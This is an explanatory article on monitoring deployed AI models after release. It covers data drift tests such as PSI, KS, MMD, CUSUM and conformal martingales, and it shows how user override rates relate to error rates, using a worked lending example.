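# Monitoring deployed AI models through data drift and user overrides

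## What is monitored once a model is in use

Model monitoring means measuring how an AI model behaves after an organisation has started using it. A model here is a program that turns an input (a loan application, a chest X-ray, a question typed into a chatbot) into an output (a score, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text) using patterns its developers fitted to past examples. Before release, developers test the model on cases for which they already have the true answers, called labels or "ground truth". With enough labels, they can count how often the model is wrong. After release, the model receives new cases, most of which don't have labels yet.

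Organisations therefore watch two substitutes for error. One is data drift, a change over time in the distribution of a deployed model's inputs. The other is how often users override the model by ignoring, altering or reversing its outputs. Both signals are available within days, long before most labels, but neither measures error.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score 10,000 loan applications a week and recommend approving or declining each one. In this example, 5% of the recommendations, or 500 a week, are wrong because the model recommends approving someone who will default or declining someone who would have repaid. Underwriters, the staff who make the final decision, check the recommendations and may override them. The lender cannot know the model's error rate in the week the errors occur.

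### Late, costly and missing labels

Whether a loan is labeled good or bad depends on a definition and a waiting period. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the next 24 months, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the credit card examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator. Consumer lenders normally label an account bad once it is 90 days behind, among other criteria. Bad labels come in before good ones because a borrower who never makes a payment can be identified within months, while a reliable borrower cannot be labeled good until the whole waiting period has passed.

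If the lender waits a year for labels, its model scores 520,000 applications in that time and, at a 5% error rate, gets 26,000 wrong. If the error rate doubled in the first week, the model would get 52,000 wrong before the lender had all the labels for that week.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, where the bank waits for customers to report charges they did not make, and months or years in insurance and medicine. Regulated firms also take longer to deploy a changed model because they must validate it first. Solozobov estimates that, with both delays, it can take six months or more to confirm a possible problem after detecting it.

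Some labels never arrive, because the lender sees whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a model only on accepted applicants overstates its accuracy, since they are the ones it rated least risky. A lender could fill the gap by approving some applicants at random. The paper uses such a sample from a micro-lender, but these samples are rare because, according to the FDIC manual, lending to people the bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, is prohibitively expensive and may do harm.

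In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome it is later checked against. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, raises this problem and describes one way to get labels sooner. A language model extracts a diagnosis from the radiologist's written report, and this is compared with the imaging model's prediction. The extracted diagnosis can also be wrong, so a disagreement may come from an error in either model.

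Waiting may not help with generated text, since a summary or an email has no single correct version to compare it with. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology from about 200 outside experts and from specialists at more than ten federal agencies. Participants said a lack of good labelled data makes it hard to check whether a system still works. Detecting drift is the usual fallback, but they said that is difficult too.

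### Four kinds of change

An analyst checks for data drift by comparing the model's current inputs with reference data, which are earlier inputs, usually from training or a stable period. How to interpret a difference depends on what else has changed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and true answers stays the same. For example, a lender might advertise at universities and see its share of applicants under 25 double, while a young applicant with a given income and credit history remains as likely to repay as before. The model's predictions for these applicants may be accurate or inaccurate, depending on how many such people its training data contained.

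In a label shift, the proportions of the true answers change while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. Medical writers also call it prior probability shift or prevalence shift (*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, 2024). At the lender, a label shift would occur if a rival tightened its rules and the people it turned away applied to the lender instead, raising the share of applicants who would default from 10% to 20%. Both defaulters and good payers would still have the same typical characteristics as before.

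Suppose half of all future defaulters have no savings, compared with a tenth of good payers. Before the shift, 1,400 of the week's 10,000 applicants have no savings (500 future defaulters and 900 good payers), and 36% of them would default. After the shift, 1,800 have no savings (1,000 future defaulters and 800 good payers), and 56% of them would default. The visible change in the inputs is small, from 14% of applicants without savings to 18%, but the typical applicant without savings is now more likely to default than to repay.

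Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and true answers, whether or not the inputs also change. For example, when interest rates rise, mortgage payments go up, and applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year's default more often. Similarly, radiologists might have attributed a patchy pattern on chest X-rays to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might now attribute it to COVID-19. Dolin and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which the inputs stay fixed. These cases are the hardest to detect because comparing inputs cannot reveal them. When Solozobov injected changes into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions, the label-free indicators detected every covariate shift but missed the concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

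The categories overlap. In the rival-lender case, the meaning of "no savings" changed, so it is also concept drift on the wide definition. Label shift is still a useful separate category, because an analyst who assumes that each group looks the same as before can estimate the new proportions without labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) states that this task is impossible without some assumption about how inputs and answers have changed.

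A data fault is an error in the pipeline that feeds the model. For example, the lender's income field might arrive as zero for every applicant after a software update. The applicants have not changed, so the remedy is to repair the pipeline. Retraining the model on the faulty data would make matters worse. In a real case, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. Until 8 April, some scoring models calculated date-based inputs, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Lenders that bought the affected scores carried the error into their own decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025), in an order against Equifax, found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that thousands may have got worse credit terms as a result.

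Any of these changes can happen without raising the error rate. A shift is harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a stated tolerance. If the lender tolerates a rise of one percentage point, the threshold is 600 wrong recommendations a week. Dolin and colleagues therefore treat whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse as separate statistical tests. The second test normally needs labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method that looks for harmful shifts directly, with guarantees that hold under certain assumptions.

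### What counts as an override

An underwriter can ignore a lending model's recommendation and decide from the file, alter it by approving a smaller loan than the model proposed, or reverse it by declining an applicant the model favoured. These three kinds of override come from the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It is the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance to US banks, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced. Similarly, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

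The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs shown to users in a period. If underwriters override 300 recommendations in a week, the rate is 3% when they saw all 10,000 and 7.5% when they saw only 4,000. Neither rate is directly comparable to the 5% error rate, because the 300 overrides may include many of the 500 errors or none.

In an explicit override, the user records that they are overriding the model and gives a reason. For example, an underwriter clicks "decline" and picks "recent job loss" from a menu, which gives the lender a case to study. The reason doesn't necessarily indicate a defect in the model. According to the FDIC manual, an override brings in information that the scoring system does not consider. The model may therefore have scored the application correctly on the information it had.

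Implicit overrides show up only in users' behaviour, such as rewriting half of a chatbot's draft, rephrasing a question or closing the window. In lending, an underwriter may adjust the income figure and rerun the score until the output matches their own judgement. Such behaviour is common but ambiguous, because a person may close a window out of frustration or because the first answer was enough. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops thought that organisations make too little use of this automatically collected data. They were also sceptical of pop-up surveys as an alternative, since most users ignore them and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

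Ignoring a recommendation is the hardest of the three acts to log, because an underwriter who never opens it but reaches the same decision leaves the same record as one who followed it.

Overrides also affect which labels the lender gets. When an underwriter declines an applicant whom the model favoured, the lender never observes the outcome, but when she approves one whom the model would have declined, it gains a label it would otherwise lack. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders who reject anyone with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, even when the score is good. If the model has no access to court records, which labels are missing then depends on information outside its data, and this makes statistical correction harder.

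### From changed input to harm

Organisations hope the two signals will expose vulnerabilities, which can be accidental weaknesses or ones that people can exploit. The lender's model, for example, has an accidental weakness: it misjudges irregular incomes because it saw few self-employed people in training. An exploitable weakness is one that loan brokers could use, as when they discover that the model treats a single large deposit as steady income and coach their clients to make one. A weakness that starts as an accident can later be exploited. The terminology is also unsettled in practice, and one participant quoted by Rao and colleagues did not know where to report odd model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security hole.

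Data drift is a property of a batch of inputs, and an override is a person's action. The two are measured at different points in the sequence from a changed input to harm, and neither shows either sort of weakness directly.

| Stage | At the lender | What the lender can record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | More self-employed people apply | **Data drift**, against reference data | Within days |
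| Output | The model favours applicants who will default | The scores, with no mark to show which are wrong | At once |
| User reaction | Underwriters accept, ignore, alter or reverse | **Override rate** | Within days |
| Harm | Borrowers default; sound applicants go without credit | Defaults on loans it made; nothing about refusals | Months or years later, or never |

Data drift and user overrides can both be misleading signs of model error. Inputs can drift without affecting accuracy, and the model was already making 500 errors a week before anything drifted. Solozobov describes fraudsters deliberately avoiding visible drift by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. Users may accept a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. They may also override a correct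 output because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Users who receive too many irrelevant warnings develop alert fatigue and dismiss them unread, which raises the override rate regardless of the quality of any single warning.

Several kinds of evidence help show how often each link in the monitoring chain fails, but each has limits. Researchers can prove mathematically that a given change is undetectable from inputs alone, or calculate the override rate that a stated user behaviour would produce, but they need data to learn how users actually behave. In benchmark experiments, researchers have all the labels and often create the shift themselves, so they can count misses and false alarms exactly, though the changes may be tidier than those in a real loan market. Experiments with people measure how many planted errors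 participants catch, usually with less at stake than in a real job. Records from hospitals, courts and other workplaces capture real decisions made under real pressure, but labels that are missing in deployment are missing from these records too. Security research shows what an attacker with particular knowledge and access can do, but not how many such attackers exist. Surveys and official guidance document what organisations do and what regulators expect of them, but not whether those practices catch errors.

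## Theory: testing whether a model's inputs have changed

A drift test measures how much a sample of current inputs differs from a sample of the reference data. The analyst chooses, in order, the reference data, the period of current data to compare with it, the representation of the inputs, the test, and the threshold for an alarm. A poor choice at any step can hide a real change or raise a false alarm.

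### Reference data and time window

The training data are the natural reference, because developers measured the model's accuracy on cases from the same source. But the lender's training data contain only applicants who received loans, since nobody else has a label. Comparing them with everyone who now applies would show a large difference on the first day. The lender could avoid this by using all applicants from an earlier period as the reference, such as the model's first month in use.

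A fixed reference also becomes outdated. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, applied several drift measures to 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club, spanning 11 years. In the later periods, ordinary change over the years raised the combined severity score to its maximum, so the score could no longer show whether a new problem had appeared.

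The analyst can instead use the previous week as the reference, but slow change is then hard to detect. If the share of self-employed applicants rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, it goes from 10% to just over 20% in a year. With 10,000 applicants a week, though, the share can easily move by 0.8 points from one week to the next by chance, so few of the weekly comparisons would raise an alarm.

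The length of the current window also affects the comparison. If the income field arrives as zero for a single day, a daily comparison shows zeros for every applicant, while a monthly one shows them for about 3%. But a shorter window contains fewer cases, and small samples differ more by chance.

### Representation

The simplest approach is to test each field of the application separately, which also shows which fields have changed. However, this misses changes in how the fields combine. Suppose half the applicants in the reference data are young with low incomes and half are older with high incomes. If half the new applicants are young with high incomes and half are older with low incomes, age and income each still split 50–50. Separate tests would not detect the change, even though the reference data contains no applicants like the new ones.

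Testing each pixel separately is not much use for images because they have too many pixels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore compress each image into a few numbers and test those. One way is principal components analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Another is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code from which it can rebuild the original. Compression gives many different inputs the same code, so it can hide a shift. Rabanser and colleagues think this is very unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it, and they do not offer the method as a defence against attackers.

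The monitored model reduces each input to a score or a recommendation, so the analyst can test those outputs instead of the inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* introduced this approach, which did best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the lender's model recommends declining 68% of future defaulters and 2% of good payers. With 1,000 future defaulters among 10,000 applicants, it recommends declining 860 people (680 defaulters and 180 good payers) and makes 500 errors (320 defaulters approved and 180 good payers declined). If a label shift doubles the number of future defaulters, it recommends declining 1,520.

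In principle, this test can detect any label shift as long as the model's confusion matrix is invertible. The confusion matrix is the table of how often the model gives each output for each true answer. For the lender, this only requires that the model decline defaulters and good payers at different rates.

A model's average output can also stay almost the same when its inputs change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) simulates such a case. The share of customers with no credit card at another bank fell from 50% to 30%, which raised the risk of default, while the share with no recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40%, which lowered it. The average probability of default fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%, so an analyst watching that average would have concluded that the population was stable.

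### The test

The most common measure in banking is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now (p) with the share in the reference data (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over all bins. Each term is zero or positive, because p − q and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the lender divides its reference applicants into four income bins of 25% each, and the current shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from lowest income to highest. The terms are 0.071, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.137, so the PSI is about 0.23. The top and bottom bins both changed by 15 percentage points, but the top bin contributes almost twice as much because its share fell by more than half.

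If a bin is empty in one sample and occupied in the other, the PSI is infinite. This happened in du Pisanie and colleagues' simulation when a few customers appeared in a previously empty bin for very large debts. An analyst can merge such bins with others or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, advise at least five expected cases per bin and describe 10 to 20 bins as typical in credit risk.

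The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. For every value z, the analyst computes the share of cases at or below z in each sample, written F(z), and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

In the income example, the cumulative shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in the reference data and 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% now, so D is 0.20. The KS statistic requires ordered values, so it suits income but not the channel through which a customer applied, such as a branch, website or phone call.

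The chi-squared test works for unordered categories. It compares the observed count in each category and sample (O) with the count expected if both samples had the same proportions (E):

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With 100 applicants in each sample, the bottom income bin holds 25 old and 40 new cases, compared with an expected 32.5 of each. Over all four bins, X² is 10.9. If nothing had changed, X² would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no change.

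Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, not single fields. It uses a kernel, a function k that is high for two similar inputs and low for two dissimilar ones:

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, inputs resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. In the example of age and income, MMD² detects a change that separate tests of the two fields missed. Suppose the kernel is a crude one that equals 1 when two applicants match on both fields and 0 otherwise. Two applicants from the same sample match half the time, but applicants from different samples never match, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.

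*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the equivalent definition behind the name, which is the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function in a family fixed by the kernel can produce. Analysts often use a Gaussian kernel, which declines smoothly with the distance between two inputs. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the usual rule for setting the scale of that decline, which is to use the median distance between all pairs of cases.

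To test whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the tags "old" and "new" among the cases, recomputes MMD each time, and compares the original value with the results. The computation grows quickly with sample size because MMD uses pairs of cases, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million pairs. Rabanser and colleagues ran the test on at most 1,000 new cases.

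A domain classifier is a second model trained to predict whether an input is old or new. The analyst labels each input by its origin, shuffles the old and new inputs together, trains the classifier on one part of the pool, and tests it on the rest. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains that accuracy should stay near 50% if the two samples come from the same distribution. In the income example, the best possible rule is to predict "new" for the two lower bins and "old" for the two upper ones. This rule is right for 70% of new applicants and 50% of old ones, or 60% overall.

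The classifier can handle images and combinations of fields, and it ranks inputs by how much they differ from the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the most different cases and checking the monitored model's accuracy on them, as a rough guide to whether the shift is harmful. However, cases used to train the classifier cannot also be used in the test, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets.

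### The threshold

Banks usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as no material change, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a sign that the model may need rebuilding. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who did not derive them from a statistical test. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without considering how often they cause false alarms or missed changes.

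The cut-offs also vary between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2, and Solozobov describes 0.2 as a common industry rule. The lender's income PSI of 0.23 would count as a significant change under that convention, but as a matter for investigation under Lewis's.

The cut-offs also don't depend on sample size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu give the distribution of the PSI when the population has not changed. With B bins and samples of n and m cases, it is approximately a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). Its average is therefore (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, an unchanged population has an average PSI of 0.18, well inside the range where investigation is recommended. With 10,000 cases in each, the average is 0.0018.

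Potgieter and colleagues confirmed the small-sample problem by simulation. With 50 cases and ten bins, the PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of runs even though nothing had changed. They also object that, with 500 cases, the PSI almost never exceeded 0.25 when its true value was 0.1. This objection is weaker, because a large sample estimates the PSI accurately and 0.1 is below 0.25. Whether a shift of that size justifies a new model is a business decision.

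Significance tests account for sample size, but in large samples they detect changes too small to matter. The 5% threshold for the KS statistic is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes, so it falls to a tenth when both samples grow a hundredfold. The table applies 5% thresholds to the income example.

| Statistic | Income example | Threshold, 100 cases per sample | Threshold, 10,000 cases per sample |
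|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| KS | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Chi-squared | 10.9 with 100 cases; 1,090 with 10,000 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Domain classifier, half the cases held back for testing | 60% accuracy at best | 61% | 51% |

At the lender's weekly volume, a difference of two percentage points in the share of applicants below some income is enough to trigger a KS alarm. In a starker example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning chance would produce so large a difference about once in 700 tries. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001. Eck and colleagues (2022), whom Solozobov cites, ran KS tests on deployed supply-chain models and found that every result was highly significant but practically unimportant.

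It is more useful to test whether the change exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues build a test around a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share, with a green, amber or red result. However, their recommended formula makes δ shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases in 20 bins of 500, shifts equivalent to about 15 cases per bin turn the result from green to amber, and shifts equivalent to about 31 turn it red. This largely brings back the problem of alarms over trivial changes. Simply fixing δ at a larger value is not an option, because the test relies on an approximation that holds only for shifts that are small relative to sampling noise.

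Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which does not depend on sample size. The analyst takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds up the results. In the income example this gives 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%. A manager can understand that figure, but must still decide how much overlap is enough.

No single PSI cut-off will suit every feature, since a model may depend heavily on one feature and hardly at all on another. In another of du Pisanie and colleagues' simulations, six features each shifted by five percentage points. None had a PSI above 0.025, yet the average probability of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, or 75 more defaults per 10,000 customers. Conversely, a high PSI may be harmless. *CredWise* (2026) compares loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. The PSI for the share of their revolving credit limit that borrowers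 were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, above every customary cut-off, but according to the paper this does not by itself establish that the model got worse.

### Many tests, repeated every day

At a 5% threshold, one test in twenty raises an alarm when nothing has changed. If the lender tests 50 independent features a day, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it will have at least one on about 92% of days.

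The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature now raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.1%. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. The KS threshold for samples of 10,000 rises from 0.019 to 0.028, so the lender will miss some smaller changes. The correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as income and loan size are.

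Even after correcting for 50 features, the lender would still have false alarms on about 18 days a year, because it repeats the tests daily with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day. Testing each day separately also ignores evidence from earlier days, and ten slightly unusual days in a row are stronger evidence of a change than one.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations:

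S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − k)

Here z is the day's value, in standard deviations above its reference average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose the lender tracks the share of applicants without savings, which is normally 14%. With about 1,430 applicants a day, one standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points. If the share rises to 14.9%, S rises by an average of 0.5 a day on a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the chart raises an alarm after about ten days. A rule that raises an alarm only when a single day's value is at least three standard deviations above average would take about 44 days. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 900 days.

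Other sequential tests keep a stated limit on false alarms however often the analyst looks, without assuming a normal distribution. One way to build them is as a series of bets. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, on terms that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The money then has no tendency to grow, and mathematicians call its path a martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make it large:

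P(the money ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

With the alarm set at 100, the lender therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if it checks after each application for years.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how to place the bets. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, such as its distance from the nearest earlier case. Its conformal p-value is the fraction of cases so far, including itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data have not changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on low values multiplies the money by 1 − (p − 0.5), which is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would multiply the money more than a hundredfold.

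This controls false alarms, but a lasting change of no importance will also make the money grow and can trigger an alarm. Prinster and colleagues address this with the weighted conformal test martingale, which estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and gives earlier cases of that kind more weight. An alarm then means that the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or that the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct. A hospital that begins to see more young adults, whose risk of sepsis is low and easy to predict, would ideally get no alarm.

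A second martingale tests only the inputs. The likely cause is an extreme covariate shift if both raise an alarm, and concept drift if only the weighted one does. The weighted test needs labels, because its strangeness score compares the prediction with the true answer, so the lender can run only the input test until borrowers have had time to repay or default.

The theory also requires that, given the values of the earlier cases, each new case not depend on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues added it after a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 revealed the omission. The correction did not affect the practical method.

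Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm however long monitoring runs, which makes alarms slower. For monitoring over a set period, Prinster and colleagues use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which instead guarantees that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. In their experiments they set c at 20,000, which would be two weeks of applications at the lender.

### Why inputs alone cannot establish error

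Suppose the lender receives the same 10,000 applications in two possible worlds, and the model gives them the same scores and recommendations in both. In one world, the model makes its usual 500 errors. In the other, a large employer closes a month later and 500 more of the approved applicants default, so the model has made 1,000 errors. Every test on inputs or outputs gives the same result in both worlds, because the inputs and outputs are the same.

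Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the old inputs and answers and of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new inputs, unless some assumption leaves only one possible relation between the new inputs and their answers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for models that return a set of plausible answers instead of one. Even unlimited new inputs are not enough to determine how large those sets need to be.

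Solozobov found that under pure concept drift, the four label-free measures did not change at all in either the Lending Club loans or the 590,000 transactions. They could not have changed, because none of them used the labels.

One way to estimate the new error rate is to assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and answers has not. The lender can then reweight its old results to match the new mix of applicants. Suppose the model was wrong on 14% of applicants under 25 and 4% of the rest, and the under-25s made up a tenth of applicants, for an overall error rate of 5%. If their share doubles, the expected error rate is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 4% = 6%, the most the lender will tolerate. The calculation also requires the old data to include every kind of new applicant. If the lender has no past borrowers under 21, it cannot use reweighting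 to estimate the model's error rate on them.

An alternative assumption is label shift, in which the share of defaulters changes but defaulters and good payers each look the same as before. The lender can then estimate the new share from the model's outputs. In the earlier example, recommended refusals rose to 15.2% of applicants. The model recommends refusing 68% of future defaulters and 2% of good payers, so if d is the new share of future defaulters, then 0.68d + 0.02(1 − d) = 0.152, which gives d = 20%. The model now makes 800 errors a week (640 defaulters approved and 160 good payers declined), above the lender's threshold of 600.

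The lender must know which assumption holds, because the same inputs can imply different numbers of defaults under each. Suppose savings were the only field on the application, and the share of applicants without savings rose from 14% to 18%, as in the rival-lender example. Under label shift, 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants will default. Under covariate shift, only 1,120 will, because applicants without savings still default at the old rate of 36% and the rest at about 6%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that is right under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

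Inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. Since half of defaulters and a tenth of good payers have no savings, a label shift alone could never push the share of borrowers without savings above 50%. If the share reached 60%, something else must have changed. But inputs can never confirm an assumption, because the true answers could still have changed in a way that doesn't affect the inputs.

A weaker assumption gives a range for the error rate instead of a single figure. If the inputs were unchanged and the lender could be sure that no more than 1% of outcomes differ from what they would have been before, the error rate would lie between 4% and 6%. The lender would have to set that 1% limit from knowledge of the loan market, because it can't be estimated from the inputs.

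The remaining option is to label a random sample of new cases, which requires no assumption about the type of shift. To estimate an error rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the lender would need about 7,300 labelled applications. Halving that margin would take four times as many. The lender would have to approve some of those applicants against the model's recommendation and then wait for them to repay or default. A hospital could get its labels within days by asking radiologists to read a random sample of X-rays.

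## Theory: what an override rate measures

Drift tests cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were, but an underwriter sometimes can. She may have read that a large local employer is closing, or heard on the phone that an applicant has just lost a job, and the model receives neither fact. Overrides can therefore provide information about errors that no test on inputs could. How much information they provide depends on how differently users treat wrong and right outputs.

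### The override formula

Let e be the model's error rate, h the chance that a user overrides a wrong output, and f the chance that a user overrides a right one. The override rate R is then:

R = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts overrides of wrong outputs, and the second counts overrides of right ones. If the lender's underwriters override 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, they override 300 of the week's 500 wrong recommendations and 950 of its 9,500 right ones. The override rate is 12.5%, and only 24% of the overrides correct an error. These underwriters are six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but right ones outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

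| Situation | Override rate | Overrides that correct an error | Errors accepted per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (e = 5%, h = 60%, f = 10%) | 12.5% | 300 of 1,250 | 200 |
| The model's errors double (e = 10%) | 15.0% | 600 of 1,500 | 400 |
| Underwriters become warier (f = 13%) | 15.4% | 300 of 1,535 | 200 |
| Underwriters catch fewer errors (h = 40%) | 11.5% | 200 of 1,150 | 300 |
| Errors double and underwriters catch fewer (e = 10%, h = 35%) | 12.5% | 350 of 1,250 | 650 |

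If the override rate rises from 12.5% to about 15%, a manager cannot tell whether the model is making twice as many errors or the underwriters have become slightly more suspicious. In the last row, the number of accepted errors more than triples while the override rate stays the same.

Near the starting point, raising f by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the override rate, while the same rise in e adds 0.5 and in h only 0.05. The rate therefore depends mostly on how users treat correct outputs and very little on whether they catch wrong ones.

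Both h and f can change while the model stays the same. In an online experiment on used-car prices, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), some participants were shown that the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed. They then followed the advice more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Workplace rules can also affect how often people override a model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child welfare hotline where staff need a supervisor's approval to close certain high-scoring cases without an investigation. A lender that introduced a similar rule would probably see fewer overrides the next day.

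Users' decisions would sometimes differ from a model's output even if they never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges deciding on bail saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random subset of cases. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the cases where they did not see it and 24.5% of the cases where they did.

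### Working back to the error rate

An organisation that knows h and f can solve the formula for the error rate:

e = (R − f) / (h − f)

With R at 12.5%, this gives an error rate of 2.5 / 50, or 5%. With R at 15%, it gives 10%. But if R rose to 15.4% because f had risen to 13%, and the analyst still used the old f of 10%, the formula would give an error rate of 10.7% for a model that had not changed.

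Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it clears. An override works like a positive test for a model error, so h is the sensitivity and 1 − f is the specificity.

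If h equals f, users override wrong and right outputs equally often. The override rate then equals f whatever the error rate is, and the error rate can't be calculated because the denominator is zero. The calculation can also give impossible answers. For example, if the override rate was 12.5% and an analyst assumed f was 13%, the calculated error rate would be about −1%. Unless sampling error explains that result, the assumed values cannot be right.

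When h and f are close but not equal, the error rate can be estimated, but only imprecisely. If h and f are known exactly, the estimate's variance is R(1 − R) / [n(h − f)²], where n is the number of decisions. For the lender's 10,000 weekly decisions, the estimated error rate is 5% plus or minus 1.3 points, with 95% confidence. If underwriters overrode only 20% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, the margin would be about 6 points, which is larger than the 5% error rate.

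Uncertainty about h and f adds to this. Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

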